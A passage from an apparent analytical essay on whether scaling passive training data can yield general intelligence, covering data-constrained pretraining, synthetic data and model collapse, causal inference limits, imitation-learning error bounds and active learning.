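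They also tested a more practical case by further training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models that trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained with the original settings on 73 billion tokens. Some of the gain came from ordinary tuning, since smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

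The main reservation is that these experiments were small. The main one used 200 million tokens, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 165,000 times as much text. Kim and his co-authors repeated the comparison at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest that the advantage stays about the same as data grows. But they fitted those curves to only four points over an eightfold range, and they expect the fits to be noisy. These techniques also change the training method, so using them is no longer naive data scaling, although they still use only passive data.

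Two later papers improve on these recipes, though neither uses more than 400 million distinct tokens. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues trained models on each passage in two forms, as written and with random tokens hidden. The model predicts the next token in both, so it can't rely as much on memorised details of the context. Added to strong weight decay, this lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text.

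Xu and his co-authors took the idea from diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) had reported that such models do better than ordinary ones on repeated data. Xu's team reproduced that result at the usual weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage had come from regularising the ordinary model too weakly. Multiplying the gains that different papers report would be a mistake, since several techniques may be fixing the same problem.

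In October 2026, Baron, Berman and colleagues found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that following the law from Lovelace and colleagues could also make models worse as compute grew. On 100 million tokens, loss under that law reached a low of 3.35 at 10^19 FLOP before rising. The new paper adds rules for adjusting weight decay and learning rate to the size of the run, and a term for ensemble size. Their method reached 3.27 with the same compute and just under 3.20 with ten times more. Better tuning without an ensemble delayed the rise in loss but did not prevent it.

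Their rule of thumb is that an ensemble becomes worthwhile when compute exceeds about 1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of tokens in the dataset. That is about 2 × 10^19 FLOP for 100 million tokens and about 6 × 10^30 for 100 trillion. The second figure is more than 100 times the compute of the training run at which Villalobos and his co-authors expect demand for text to meet supply. It might be badly off, because it extends the rule to datasets 250,000 times larger than any in the experiments. But if the rule is even roughly right, developers would need far more compute than they have before ensembles helped much with the full stock of text.

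### The plateau on fixed data

Villalobos and colleagues used the Chinchilla law to build a toy model of what happens if the dataset stays at 300 trillion tokens and only the network grows. In this model, progress continues by about as much as 100 times more compute would bring if text were plentiful, and then levels off.

Under the scaling law, an infinitely large network would remove only the loss caused by limited network size, which is about half of the reducible loss when compute is split optimally between network size and data. A developer with unlimited text could achieve the same reduction with roughly 50 to 90 times more compute. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, even a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years, so larger networks can provide at most about three years of progress without more text. Getting close to that limit would take more than a hundredfold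 increase in compute, because the network would be far larger than the most efficient size.

The toy model probably overstates the gain from size under a given recipe. In the Chinchilla law, having too little text raises the loss by the same amount for models of every size. Xu and colleagues found that the increase was greater for larger models, so they need more text to show their advantage. On the other hand, the toy model leaves out improvements in the recipe, which can lower the plateau.

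Kim and colleagues' fitted curves put the loss with unlimited data at about 1.9. With 200 million tokens, the standard recipe ended about 1.8 above that, and the best recipe closed a little under a third of the gap. Closing the rest would take more text or methods they did not try. If the full 5.17-fold gain held for the whole stock of text, it would cover about 2.4 years of demand that doubles annually. That would help, but each such gain is a one-off, so developers would have to keep finding new ones as demand grew.

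### Whether a model can learn from generated text

Synthetic data looks like a way out, because a model can produce as many tokens as anyone is willing to pay for. There is a well-known argument that this can't work. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, says that if Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let X be the world, Y the text that people wrote about it, and Z the text that a model writes after training on Y. Z then can't carry more information about the world than Y did. Kim and colleagues note that, by this reasoning, it seems impossible for a model to do better than an identical model whose output it learns from.

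They trained a 300-million-parameter model on their 200 million tokens, had it generate text, and then trained a new model of the same size and design on a mixture of the generated and original text. The new model did better than the first, and better than any 300-million-parameter model trained in the ordinary way. Its loss roughly matched the 3.43 they had estimated for an infinitely large regularised model.

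The theorem is correct, but it limits only what an ideal learner could get out of the text. Real models get much less. Suppose a page gives the rules of chess and a position in which White can force mate in five moves. The page contains all the information needed to find the mate, but a reader has to search through many moves to do so. If someone does the search and writes down the answer, a model can learn it directly. The answer is worth training on even though it adds no information that wasn't implicit in the page.

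Checking a model's output helps in a similar way. A proof checker applies fixed rules to what the model has written, so it can separate good output from bad without observing anything new. A check that uses a laboratory measurement or a person's reaction does add a new observation. Z then depends on the world through more than the original text, so the theorem no longer limits it to what that text contained. But the data is then interactive rather than passive, so the result doesn't count against the premise.

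The inequality therefore can't support the premise on its own. Someone who uses it to argue that synthetic data is useless also has to show that models already extract nearly everything from their training text, and the results on repetition and ensembles suggest that they don't.

### Model collapse

Training on generated text can also make models worse. If each model in a series learns only from the previous model's output, quality declines with each generation. This effect is called model collapse, and Shumailov and colleagues are usually cited for it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

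Sampling alone can cause some of this. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a model has learned that frequency exactly. If it then writes 10,000 documents, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease. A successor trained only on those documents never learns that the disease exists, and neither does any later model in the series. Common facts survive this process much longer than rare ones. Losing the rare ones is a serious problem if the goal is broad ability, since human text is valuable partly for its rare contents.

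This setup is harsher than necessary, because developers can keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, compares replacing the real data with keeping it. The models' errors grew without limit when synthetic data replaced the real data in each round, but the models did not collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside it. Developers can easily keep real data in the training set, since web crawls from before chatbots became common still exist.

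*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that even if accumulation avoids collapse, synthetic data can swamp the real data, and the final model may then be worse than one trained on the real data alone. If every generation adds as much text as the original dataset contained, real text makes up only a tenth of the total after nine generations. The paper also describes combining the real data with output from only the latest model, which avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small.

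### Rewriting web pages

Many developers now have a fairly small model rewrite existing web pages, for example as question-and-answer pairs or instructional passages, which is more cautious than having a model write freely. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), this became popular because the page supplies the facts, so the model needs little stored knowledge, and because the results cover more ground at lower cost than text that a large model writes from its own knowledge.

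*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) is the most extensive controlled comparison, covering more than 1,000 models. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. When the data budget was large, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than ordinary text alone. The best share of rewritten text varied with model size and data budget, but tended towards about 30 percent.

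The same experiments give mixed evidence on collapse after a single round of synthetic training. Rewritten text caused no decline at the scales tested, but mixtures with textbook-style passages that a model composed from scratch showed the patterns that theories of collapse predict. This fits the idea that the original page protects against collapse by supplying the variety that a model tends to lose when it writes without a source.

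A speed-up of five to ten times is a gain in how quickly a model reaches a given loss, so it can't be compared directly with the gains from regularisation, even though it sounds much larger. The third premise concerns how low the loss can go when the supply of real text is fixed. Faster training could save a lot of money and still end at about the same plateau.

The rewriting model's own training data also matters. A generator trained on trillions of tokens can add facts and good phrasing that weren't on the page, so a small experimental model trained on its output benefits from text outside its own dataset. A leading developer that had already used the whole stock wouldn't get that benefit, because its generator would have no further text to draw on. This worry may be exaggerated, since generators with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training data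 in the large comparison. If outside knowledge were the main source of the gains, one would expect larger generators to help more. The experiment in which Kim and his co-authors trained a model on the output of an identical one avoids the problem, because both models had access to only the same 200 million tokens.

Rewriting can also lose material. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the generator turns web documents averaging 1,243 tokens into encyclopedia-style articles averaging 708. The shorter versions probably leave out detail, but the training mixture also includes the originals.

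These methods have moved beyond small tests. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares prompts, generators and source texts by training a new model on 21 billion tokens for each combination, then uses the best combination to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens. That is about 1.5 percent of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. *BeyondWeb* also says that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data in the development of GPT-5. So the method works well enough for developers to spend heavily on it, but the published experiments don't show how much it would help a model that had already learned from nearly all public text.

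### What the same text cannot add

The third premise is too strong if "what it lacks" means enough tokens. Models don't learn everything a page contains, and repetition, better regularisation, ensembles and rewriting the text all help them learn more of it. In small experiments, these methods have matched the effect of training on several times as much text.

The premise is more plausible if "what it lacks" means facts that nobody recorded and that don't follow from anything people did record. Suppose one paper reports that a compound blocks a certain enzyme, and another reports that the enzyme contributes to a disease. A model could connect the two and write that the compound might treat the disease, even if no person had made the connection. That would be useful training data, so synthetic text can be more than a copy. But neither paper reports whether the compound is toxic or reaches the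 right tissue. Training on a thousand rewrites of both papers could make a model quicker to suggest the treatment, and perhaps more confident in it, without providing any evidence about whether it works.

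## What observation alone cannot teach

The fourth premise is that general intelligence requires some of what passive data lacks. The simplest support for it is that some facts are missing from the data, such as whether that compound is toxic. Its defenders also make two claims that are harder to judge: that a learner can't find out what causes what by watching, and that it can't learn to act well by copying.

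### Missing facts and missing steps

Jiang and colleagues point out that a fixed dataset leaves facts out and goes out of date. The second problem is easier to solve, because developers can crawl the web again every few months, and the new crawl is still passive data. Retraining could never keep a virtual assistant informed about this morning's cancelled flights, but the assistant can look those up. Jiang and colleagues object that methods for updating a model don't specify which new data to collect. This is a serious problem when each piece of data costs money, as it does in a laboratory, but a much smaller one for a web crawl, where a developer can collect nearly everything.

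Incompleteness is harder to fix, and letting a system act doesn't automatically fix it. Jiang and colleagues argue that most simulators used to train reinforcement learning agents are incomplete too. The game NetHack, for example, gives an agent a different dungeon each time, but its designers fixed what can vary, so an agent could play forever without meeting anything they hadn't included. Simulator data can therefore be as incomplete as a web crawl, even though it is interactive. To learn something that nobody has written down, a system needs contact with things people didn't fully design, such as chemical reactions or customers.

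Web text also records finished work more often than the steps that led to it. A published proof leaves out the abandoned approaches, and a finished program doesn't show the crashes that came before it. A model trained on the results gets many examples of successful work and far fewer of what to do when stuck. Some of the steps are recorded, though, because programmers post broken code on forums to ask for help, and public code repositories keep a history of changes.

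This problem is less serious when a model can reconstruct the missing steps. In mathematics it often can, because the steps follow from rules already in the text, like the mate in five moves on the chess page. A proof checker can also confirm which attempts work. But a chemist's feel for when a reaction is going wrong doesn't follow from anything in the published paper, so if chemists never describe it, a model has to learn it from another source.

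### Why observations leave the direction of cause open

Let X equal 1 when a warning lamp is lit and 0 when it is not, and let Y equal 1 when a pump is running and 0 when it is not. Each variable equals 1 half the time, and the two match 90 percent of the time. In 100 typical records, the lamp and the pump are both on in 45, both off in 45, and only one is on in 10.

If X causes Y, perhaps because the lamp's circuit also powers the pump, then the pump will run with probability 0.9 when someone switches the lamp on by hand. If Y causes X, because the running pump lights the lamp, then switching the lamp on by hand doesn't affect the pump, which still runs with probability 0.5. The probability would also be 0.5 if a hidden timer controlled both.

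| What produces the records | Probability that Y = 1 when X happens to be 1 | Probability that Y = 1 when someone sets X to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A hidden timer causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 |

All three arrangements produce records in the same proportions, so even a billion records would not distinguish them. They also have the same lowest possible loss, about 1.02 per record. A model could predict the records as well as possible and still be unable to predict what happens when someone touches the lamp.

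Observation does narrow the answer down. In the 50 cases where the lamp was on anyway, setting it to on changes nothing, and the pump was running in 45 of them. In the other 50, nobody has seen what the pump would have done if the lamp had been on. The probability that the pump runs after someone sets the lamp to on is therefore between 0.45 and 0.95. More records make the ends of this range more precise but don't bring them closer together.

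Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The hierarchy, which they name after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sorts questions into seeing, doing and imagining. Questions about seeing concern how likely Y is when X happens to be 1. Questions about doing concern how likely Y is when someone sets X to 1, written P(Y | do(X = 1)). Questions about imagining concern what would have happened, for instance whether a patient who died untreated would have survived with treatment.

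In a causal model, each variable has a rule that computes its value from its causes and from random background factors. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules alone. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the answers at one level of the hierarchy almost never determine all the answers at the next. "Almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

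Observations alone can never determine the effects of all interventions, because every causal model has a rival that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. If the variables in the true model depend on each other, one can build such a rival by letting a single hidden factor set all of them, like the timer in the last row of the table.

The theorem assumes a finite number of variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. The assumption that matters most in practice is that the learner knows nothing about the system except the data. Bareinboim and colleagues say that the theorem does not make causal inference impossible in general, because people often know more than that.

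### What assumptions can add

The same researchers give an example in which the observations are misleading. Among patients who took a certain drug, 74 percent survived, compared with 32 percent of those who didn't take it. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25 percent would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40 percent would. This is because a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug helps them but kills everyone else. Resistant patients usually show a particular symptom, and doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with it.

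Suppose the records include the symptom, and suppose the doctors based their prescriptions on nothing else that affects survival. Observation is then enough. Of the patients with the symptom who took the drug, all survived, and of those without the symptom who took it, 1.6 percent did. About 24 percent of all patients have the symptom. Weighting the two groups by their share of the population gives

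0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

which is the correct survival rate if everyone takes the drug. But the calculation is only as good as the assumption about the doctors, and nothing in the records shows whether it is true.

Other assumptions can work without knowledge of the particular case. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, mention a known result for continuous variables. If all effects are linear, the random noise does not follow a bell curve, and no hidden factor affects two variables at once, observations alone identify the whole causal model.

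For example, let X be a random number between 0 and 1, and let Y be X plus a second, independent random number from the same range. Knowing X always narrows Y to a range of width 1. Knowing Y narrows X to a range whose width depends on Y: if Y is 0.1, X is between 0 and 0.1, but if Y is 1, X could be anywhere between 0 and 1. This asymmetry shows that Y depends on X and not the reverse. It disappears if both random numbers are drawn from bell curves, and it is also absent from the lamp and pump examples.

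Ibeling and Icard argue that data can't verify, even in principle, assumptions strong enough to support causal conclusions. Their formal result concerns the step from doing to imagining, but the lamp example has the same problem at the step from observing to doing. Someone who assumes there is no hidden timer may well be right, but the records would look the same if there were one.

### Other people's experiments in text

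The records so far have all been observations, but the text that language models train on also contains many reports of experiments. If a technician writes that the pump ran in 90 of the 100 trials in which she switched the lamp on by hand, a model that trains on the sentence gets the number that a billion observational records could not provide. The text is still passive data, since the technician didn't write it with the model in mind. The hierarchy theorem therefore limits what can be learned from purely observational data, which is a much narrower category than passive data.

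*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a paper on a system that proposes experiments, makes a similar point about textbooks, which contain many descriptions of what happens when someone clamps or removes part of a system. A language model learns the patterns in these descriptions, and the patterns track real causes because the writers understood the systems.

A model given experimental results may not use them. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small models on invented worlds in which two variables tended to move in opposite directions even though raising one raised the other. All the training questions were about interventions. With only observations in the prompt, a model got the direction of the effect wrong in 29 of 50 worlds. It got 19 wrong with a mixture of observations and experiments, and 4 wrong with experiments alone, about as many as measurement noise would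 produce. When Xun deleted the observations from the mixed prompts, the same model used the experiments correctly.

Most of these models had only about 26 million parameters, although the pattern also appeared at 930 million. The prompts contained bare numbers with no explanation, so large language models given ordinary prose may do better. Still, web text probably mentions far more correlations than experiments, so the result is a reason for caution.

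Another objection is that text covers only the experiments people have done and written up. Some researchers have concluded that language models can only recite the causal knowledge in their training data and should not be expected to handle new causal relationships.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system that has only watched experiments can carry out its own. They built a simple environment with five variables, A to E, and randomly changed the causal links between them in every episode. An agent first had five steps in which it could set a variable and see how the others changed. It then got a goal, such as making E as large as possible.

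A program that always played optimally provided the demonstrations. It set each variable once, worked out the network from the results, and chose the best action for the goal. The agent learned only to predict the program's next action, and it never acted during training.

The researchers also excluded from training any episode in which D influenced E, directly or through other variables, although the two could still be correlated through a shared cause. In the test episodes, D was the strongest influence on E. An agent that had only learned the causal facts in its data would have ignored D. It couldn't have solved the test by relabeling the variables either, because each had its own fixed input and action.

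The agent nonetheless earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than those of four simpler strategies, including repeating whichever action had produced the highest value and relying on correlations. Follow-up experiments showed that the agent had to intervene on the variables at test time rather than only watch them.

This is compatible with the hierarchy theorem. The agent learned a procedure from passive data, then used it to collect the interventional data it needed. Its training data contained no evidence that D affects E, and the agent discovered this in the five steps before it received its goal.

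A harder version had ten variables. A cue marked five of them as relevant, and the expert experimented only on those. The agent then experimented correctly on sets of five variables that it had never seen together.

Explanations in words helped considerably when the task was more complex. In another environment, the agent had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, and it learned poorly unless it also learned to predict sentences explaining what each experiment had shown. In one test, the rewarded object in the training data always stood out in all three features, so the examples could not show which one mattered. Once different objects stood out in different features, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations provided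 information missing from the examples, which is encouraging for systems that learn from text.

They also gave a text version of this task to Chinchilla, which had been trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the relevant feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could handle cases in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

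These results show that passive training can produce more than recitation, but not that it produces good scientists. The networks were small and had no loops, and the expert could try everything. Lampinen and colleagues note that if causes interact, an agent has to intervene on combinations of variables, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 50 variables there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Nobody can test everything in a system of realistic size, so an experimenter has to choose which tests to run. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people and found that the models did not consistently gain from choosing their own tests.

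### Why imitators drift

Demonstrations only show what experts do in the situations experts get into. Someone who learns to drive by copying a good driver sees the car near the middle of the lane almost all the time. A small mistake takes the learner towards the edge, where there are few examples to copy, so another mistake becomes more likely. Something similar can happen to a language model that makes an error early in a proof, because it then has to continue a proof unlike those that competent mathematicians write.

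Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the standard calculation. Suppose an episode has H steps, a learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and after the first mistake it is lost for the rest of the episode. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it costs the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all steps gives the expected loss:

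εH + ε(1 − ε)(H − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1) ≤ min(H, εH²)

If the learner can instead recover immediately, each mistake affects only one step, and the expected loss is εH. The table compares the two cases for ε = 0.001.

| | Steps lost out of 100 | Steps lost out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost after the first mistake, upper bound εH² | 10 | 1,000 |
| Lost after the first mistake, exact sum | 4.9 | 368 |
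| Immediate recovery, εH | 0.1 | 1 |

An error rate of one in a thousand can be harmless or disastrous, depending on how long the task is and whether the learner can recover from its mistakes.

The usual remedy is interaction. In DAgger, the learner acts and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The training data then includes situations such as being at the edge of the lane. If a single mistake sets the learner back at most μ steps once the expert takes over, the loss is roughly μεH. When mistakes are easy to recover from, μ is small and most of the problem goes away. When mistakes are fatal, μ can be as large as H, and interaction then doesn't help.

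### When interaction helps less than expected

The calculation seems to show that imitators need interactive data. More careful analysis has weakened that conclusion.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, for a given number of demonstrations, no method can do better in the worst case than a loss proportional to H², the square of the episode length, even if the learner can question the expert while acting. Plain copying achieves this when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. The learner will not reach every situation in training. In those it missed, it knows neither what the expert would do nor what its own actions would lead to, and in the worst case one wrong choice ruins the rest of the episode.

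Knowing how the environment responds to actions helped much more. With that knowledge, they found a method whose loss grows with H^1.5 instead of H², which makes it about ten times smaller for 100 steps, ignoring constants. So in this setting, a good simulator would be more useful than an expert who answers questions.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that copying alone can keep the loss proportional to H, which people had thought required interaction. Its conditions are fairly close to how developers train language models. The learner minimises the same training objective as in pretraining and uses one set of parameters at every step. The expert must always act the same way in the same situation, and the network must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly.

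Their proof considers whole episodes instead of single steps. The learner loses no reward in an episode where it never departs from the expert, and at most H in any other episode. Its expected loss is therefore at most H times the probability of a departure. With shared parameters, this probability falls as the number of demonstrations grows, and the bound on it doesn't rise with the length of the episodes. If the probability is 1 percent, the learner loses on average at most 1 step's worth of reward in a 100-step episode, or 10 in a 1,000-step episode. If the only reward is a single point for a correct final answer, the bound on the expected loss doesn't depend on the episode's length.

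The earlier work had a higher worst-case error because the expert could follow an unrelated rule at each of the H steps, so the learner had H times as much to learn. Foster and colleagues proved that when the same parameters are used at every step, no interactive method can improve on copying in general, even if mistakes are easy to recover from. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did not fall further behind the expert as episodes got longer. The results for text generation were broadly the same, though less clear.

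These conditions don't hold exactly for language models, because human writers don't always continue a text in the same way. When the expert varies like this, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with H². Interaction can't remove that worst case either, so variation among writers is not an argument for interactive data.

The requirement that the network can represent the expert is a bigger worry, because writers know things they don't write down. If a doctor's notes show a penicillin prescription, a reader can infer that the patient probably isn't allergic, since the doctor would have checked. A model trained on such notes might write the prescription itself and then draw the same inference from its own words. Lampinen and colleagues discuss a theoretical analysis by Ortega and colleagues, who conclude that because of hidden factors like the doctor's unwritten knowledge, demonstrations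 alone are not enough in general to train a system to imitate the expert correctly when it is used.

All of these bounds also measure performance relative to the expert. A perfect imitator does as well as the people it copies, and the theory gives no reason to expect it to do better.

### Continuous actions

A learner that chooses from a finite set of options, such as words or chess moves, can copy the expert exactly. But a robot arm can move by any distance, so the learner's movement is almost always slightly off, and the proofs that assume exact agreement with the expert no longer apply.

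Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps when actions are continuous. If each step enlarged a deviation by 10 percent, an error of one millimetre would become about 14 metres after 100 steps. Their main result is that this can happen even when the expert behaves smoothly and predictably and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of any disturbance quickly die away. In some such systems, every smooth, predictable imitator makes exponentially larger errors in use than on the expert's data.

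The learner's own corrections cause the trouble. In the proof, the learner faces one of two systems and can't tell which from the demonstrations. Each expert's corrections stabilize one system but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, random commands and no commands both did better than every policy the researchers trained.

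There are ways around this result. A robot can carry out several actions in a row before it looks again, or use a diffusion policy, which generates actions through a more complex random process. Both helped in the simulation. Plain copying also works if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough to cover nearby situations. But if the system may be unstable and the learner doesn't know how it responds, no method that relies only on expert demonstrations avoids exponential growth in error.

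That limit holds in principle, but it applies to demonstrations, not to passive data in general. A large enough video collection would include skids and recoveries as well as good driving, and a learner might learn from it how a car responds to the wheel. The proof also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular robot will fail. The result hardly matters if general intelligence is defined to cover only mainly non-physical occupations.

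### What acting at test time changes

Naive data scaling restricts only how developers train a model. After training, a model that has learned only from passive data can still search the web, run code, or propose an experiment and read the result. It can therefore replace outdated facts and learn cause and effect in any system where experiments are practical. If it could switch the lamp on and off, about twenty trials would usually show whether the lamp controls the pump.

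Drift is different because it happens while the imitator is acting. The imitator needs some sign that it has gone wrong and some idea of how to recover. A programming model gets that sign when a test fails, and it may have learned how to fix broken code from forum threads. A robot may get no clear sign until it crashes.

No amount of passive data lets a model infer the result of a measurement that nobody has made if nothing on record implies it. A model also can't infer the effect of an untried intervention from observations without assumptions about how those observations arose. Such assumptions are often reasonable, as are the conditions under which imitation works for long sequences of discrete decisions, but people have to justify them case by case.

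The fourth premise is therefore true if it means that a generally intelligent system needs information from outside any passive dataset. The argument against naive data scaling needs the stronger claim that the system must get that information during training. The best reason to believe this is that a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it learns from an experiment is lost at the end of the session unless someone saves it. Saved notes may be enough for many jobs. But if a model has to become more skilled through practice, as a surgeon does, developers would probably have to train it on the results of its own actions, which are interactive data.

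## Choosing data by what the learner does not know

A system that trains on the results of its own actions can stop improving if it keeps repeating the same easy ones, so the value of interactive data depends on how well the actions are chosen. Exploration means deciding which data or experience to gather next. Knowledge-aware exploration bases that decision on an estimate of what the learner does not yet know and could learn.

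In practice, choosing data this way is a loop. For example, a system that predicts which chemicals react with each other estimates how much it would learn from testing each possible mixture. It runs the most promising tests, trains on the results, and then updates its estimates, because each result changes its predictions for untested mixtures. Only these estimates distinguish the method from random testing, so if they are wrong, the system can use up all its tests and learn little.

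### An outer loop and an inner loop

Jiang and colleagues describe a general version of this procedure, which they call generalised exploration. An outer loop adds data from outside the existing dataset or simulator, and an inner loop selects from what is already there. In their view, most exploration methods in reinforcement learning belong to the inner loop, because they change only how often an agent sees each part of a fixed simulator.

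Their virtual assistant, which chats with people and uses websites for them, starts with ordinary training on recorded conversations and demonstrations of web browsing. After its release, the outer loop collects conversations that went badly, such as ones where users ignored what the assistant offered. It also looks for patterns of failure, such as a group of websites the assistant repeatedly fails to navigate, and developers then pay people to demonstrate how to use those sites. When the assistant is very uncertain, a person takes over, and the system stores what the person did. All of this goes into the training data and the web simulator, and a generative model can produce variations on it. The inner loop then trains the assistant mainly on the examples it can still learn the most from.

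In this example, the developers request demonstrations based on what the assistant gets wrong, so the demonstrations are not passive data, even though people produce them.

Collecting interactive data without choosing it carefully can leave a system stuck. Suppose the assistant finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, so the simulator gets better at imitating Amazon's pages, and the assistant gets better at using them. Eventually it never tries another shop, although others may be cheaper. Jiang and colleagues call this the bootstrap problem and describe the point where the system gets stuck as

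θ* = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ*)}[L(Z, θ)]

D(θ*) is the data that a model with parameters θ* generates through its own behaviour, and L is the loss. The model already fits this data as well as possible, so retraining on it changes nothing. The model may be very bad at using every other shop, but it never collects data about them.

### How ten tests can replace thousands

Suppose a new alloy cracks above a certain temperature, and an engineer wants to locate that temperature to within a thousandth of her furnace's range. If she tests samples at random temperatures, she needs at least one test to land just above the cracking point, within 0.001 of it. Each test misses that stretch with probability 0.999, so the probability that m tests all miss it is

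0.999^m ≈ e^(−0.001m)

This falls to 5 percent only after about 3,000 tests.

If she chooses the temperatures, she can start in the middle of the range. A crack means the cracking point is lower, and no crack means it is higher, so either result rules out half the range. If she keeps testing the middle of what remains, ten tests narrow the range to 1/1,024 of the original. To reach an accuracy of one millionth, she would need about 3 million random tests but only 20 chosen ones.

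In learning theory, the test results are called labels, and a learner that chooses which labels to request is called an active learner. Dasgupta uses the threshold as his first example in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. The number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε grows as 1/ε when the examples are picked at random, and as log(1/ε) when the learner chooses them.

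*Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) explains how any ordinary learning method can share in this saving. If we sort m unlabelled points and find the threshold by binary search, we can infer the labels of all the points we did not query. At most log₂(m) + 1 requests therefore produce m correct labels for the method to train on. For 1,024 points, that is 11 requests.

The learner still needs all the unlabelled points, so choosing which ones to label helps most when points are easy to collect but labels are hard to obtain, as in a laboratory. In pretraining, each stretch of text already comes with its label, the next token, so careful selection mostly saves computation.

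### When choosing helps less

Suppose instead that the alloy cracks only within one narrow band of temperatures. When a test produces no crack, the engineer can't tell whether the band is higher or lower. If the band covers a thousandth of the range, she can divide the range into 1,000 slots, and each test without a crack rules out only one. She has to test about 500 of them for an even chance of finding the band, however she picks them. Dasgupta uses this kind of argument to show that active learning sometimes has no real advantage over random sampling.

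A wide band is much easier to find. If it covers a tenth of the range, random tests will hit it after about ten attempts on average, and two binary searches will then find its edges with about ten tests each. The hard part is finding the first example of something rare with no evidence of where to look.

In another of Dasgupta's examples, the learner can use a small share of the unlabelled points to find roughly where to look, and querying those points first restores the large saving in labels. But the unlabelled pool has to be big enough to contain them. If they make up one point in a million, the learner needs a pool of about a million points, so a large passive collection can make active learning work better.

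Confirming an answer can also be much harder than finding it. If the alloy never cracks, an engineer who assumes so is right from the start. Hanneke cites a proof that, in problems like this one, finding and verifying a good answer takes essentially as many labels as random sampling does.

Noise can remove the advantage too. Suppose there is only one temperature to test, and samples crack there either 50.1 or 49.9 percent of the time. The engineer needs on the order of 1/0.001², or a million, tests to find out which, and she can't reduce that number by choosing where to test. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) attributes this argument to a 2006 paper by Kääriäinen. Kääriäinen also showed that the same limit of 1/ε² can apply without noise if the true rule is not among those the learner can represent. He concluded that researchers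 should not expect exponential savings in realistic settings.

Milder noise does less damage. If each test gives the wrong result a quarter of the time, independently of the others, the engineer can repeat it 25 times and take the majority result, which is wrong about 0.3 percent of the time. Her ten steps then take 250 tests, and all ten come out right about 97 percent of the time.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy found another way to recover the saving in labels. They let the learner answer "don't know" for a penalty just below that of a random guess, so it stops requesting labels for cases that are close to a coin flip. For thresholds, the number of labels then grows only as log²(1/ε), whatever the noise. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) adds an algorithm that uses abstention to get an exponential saving with a feasible amount of computation.

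More recently, Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that choosing which examples to label always helps to some extent when no available rule is perfect. It multiplies the main term in the number of labels needed by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best available rule. If that rule is wrong 1 percent of the time, the main term is a hundredth of its size under random sampling, up to a constant factor. Unlike the saving from halving, this saving doesn't keep growing as the learner aims for higher accuracy.

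### Measuring what there is to learn

The engineer always knows which temperatures are still in doubt. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such list, so researchers give it a number that stands in for how much it could learn from each experience. They usually add this number to the ordinary reward:

total reward = task reward + β × exploration reward

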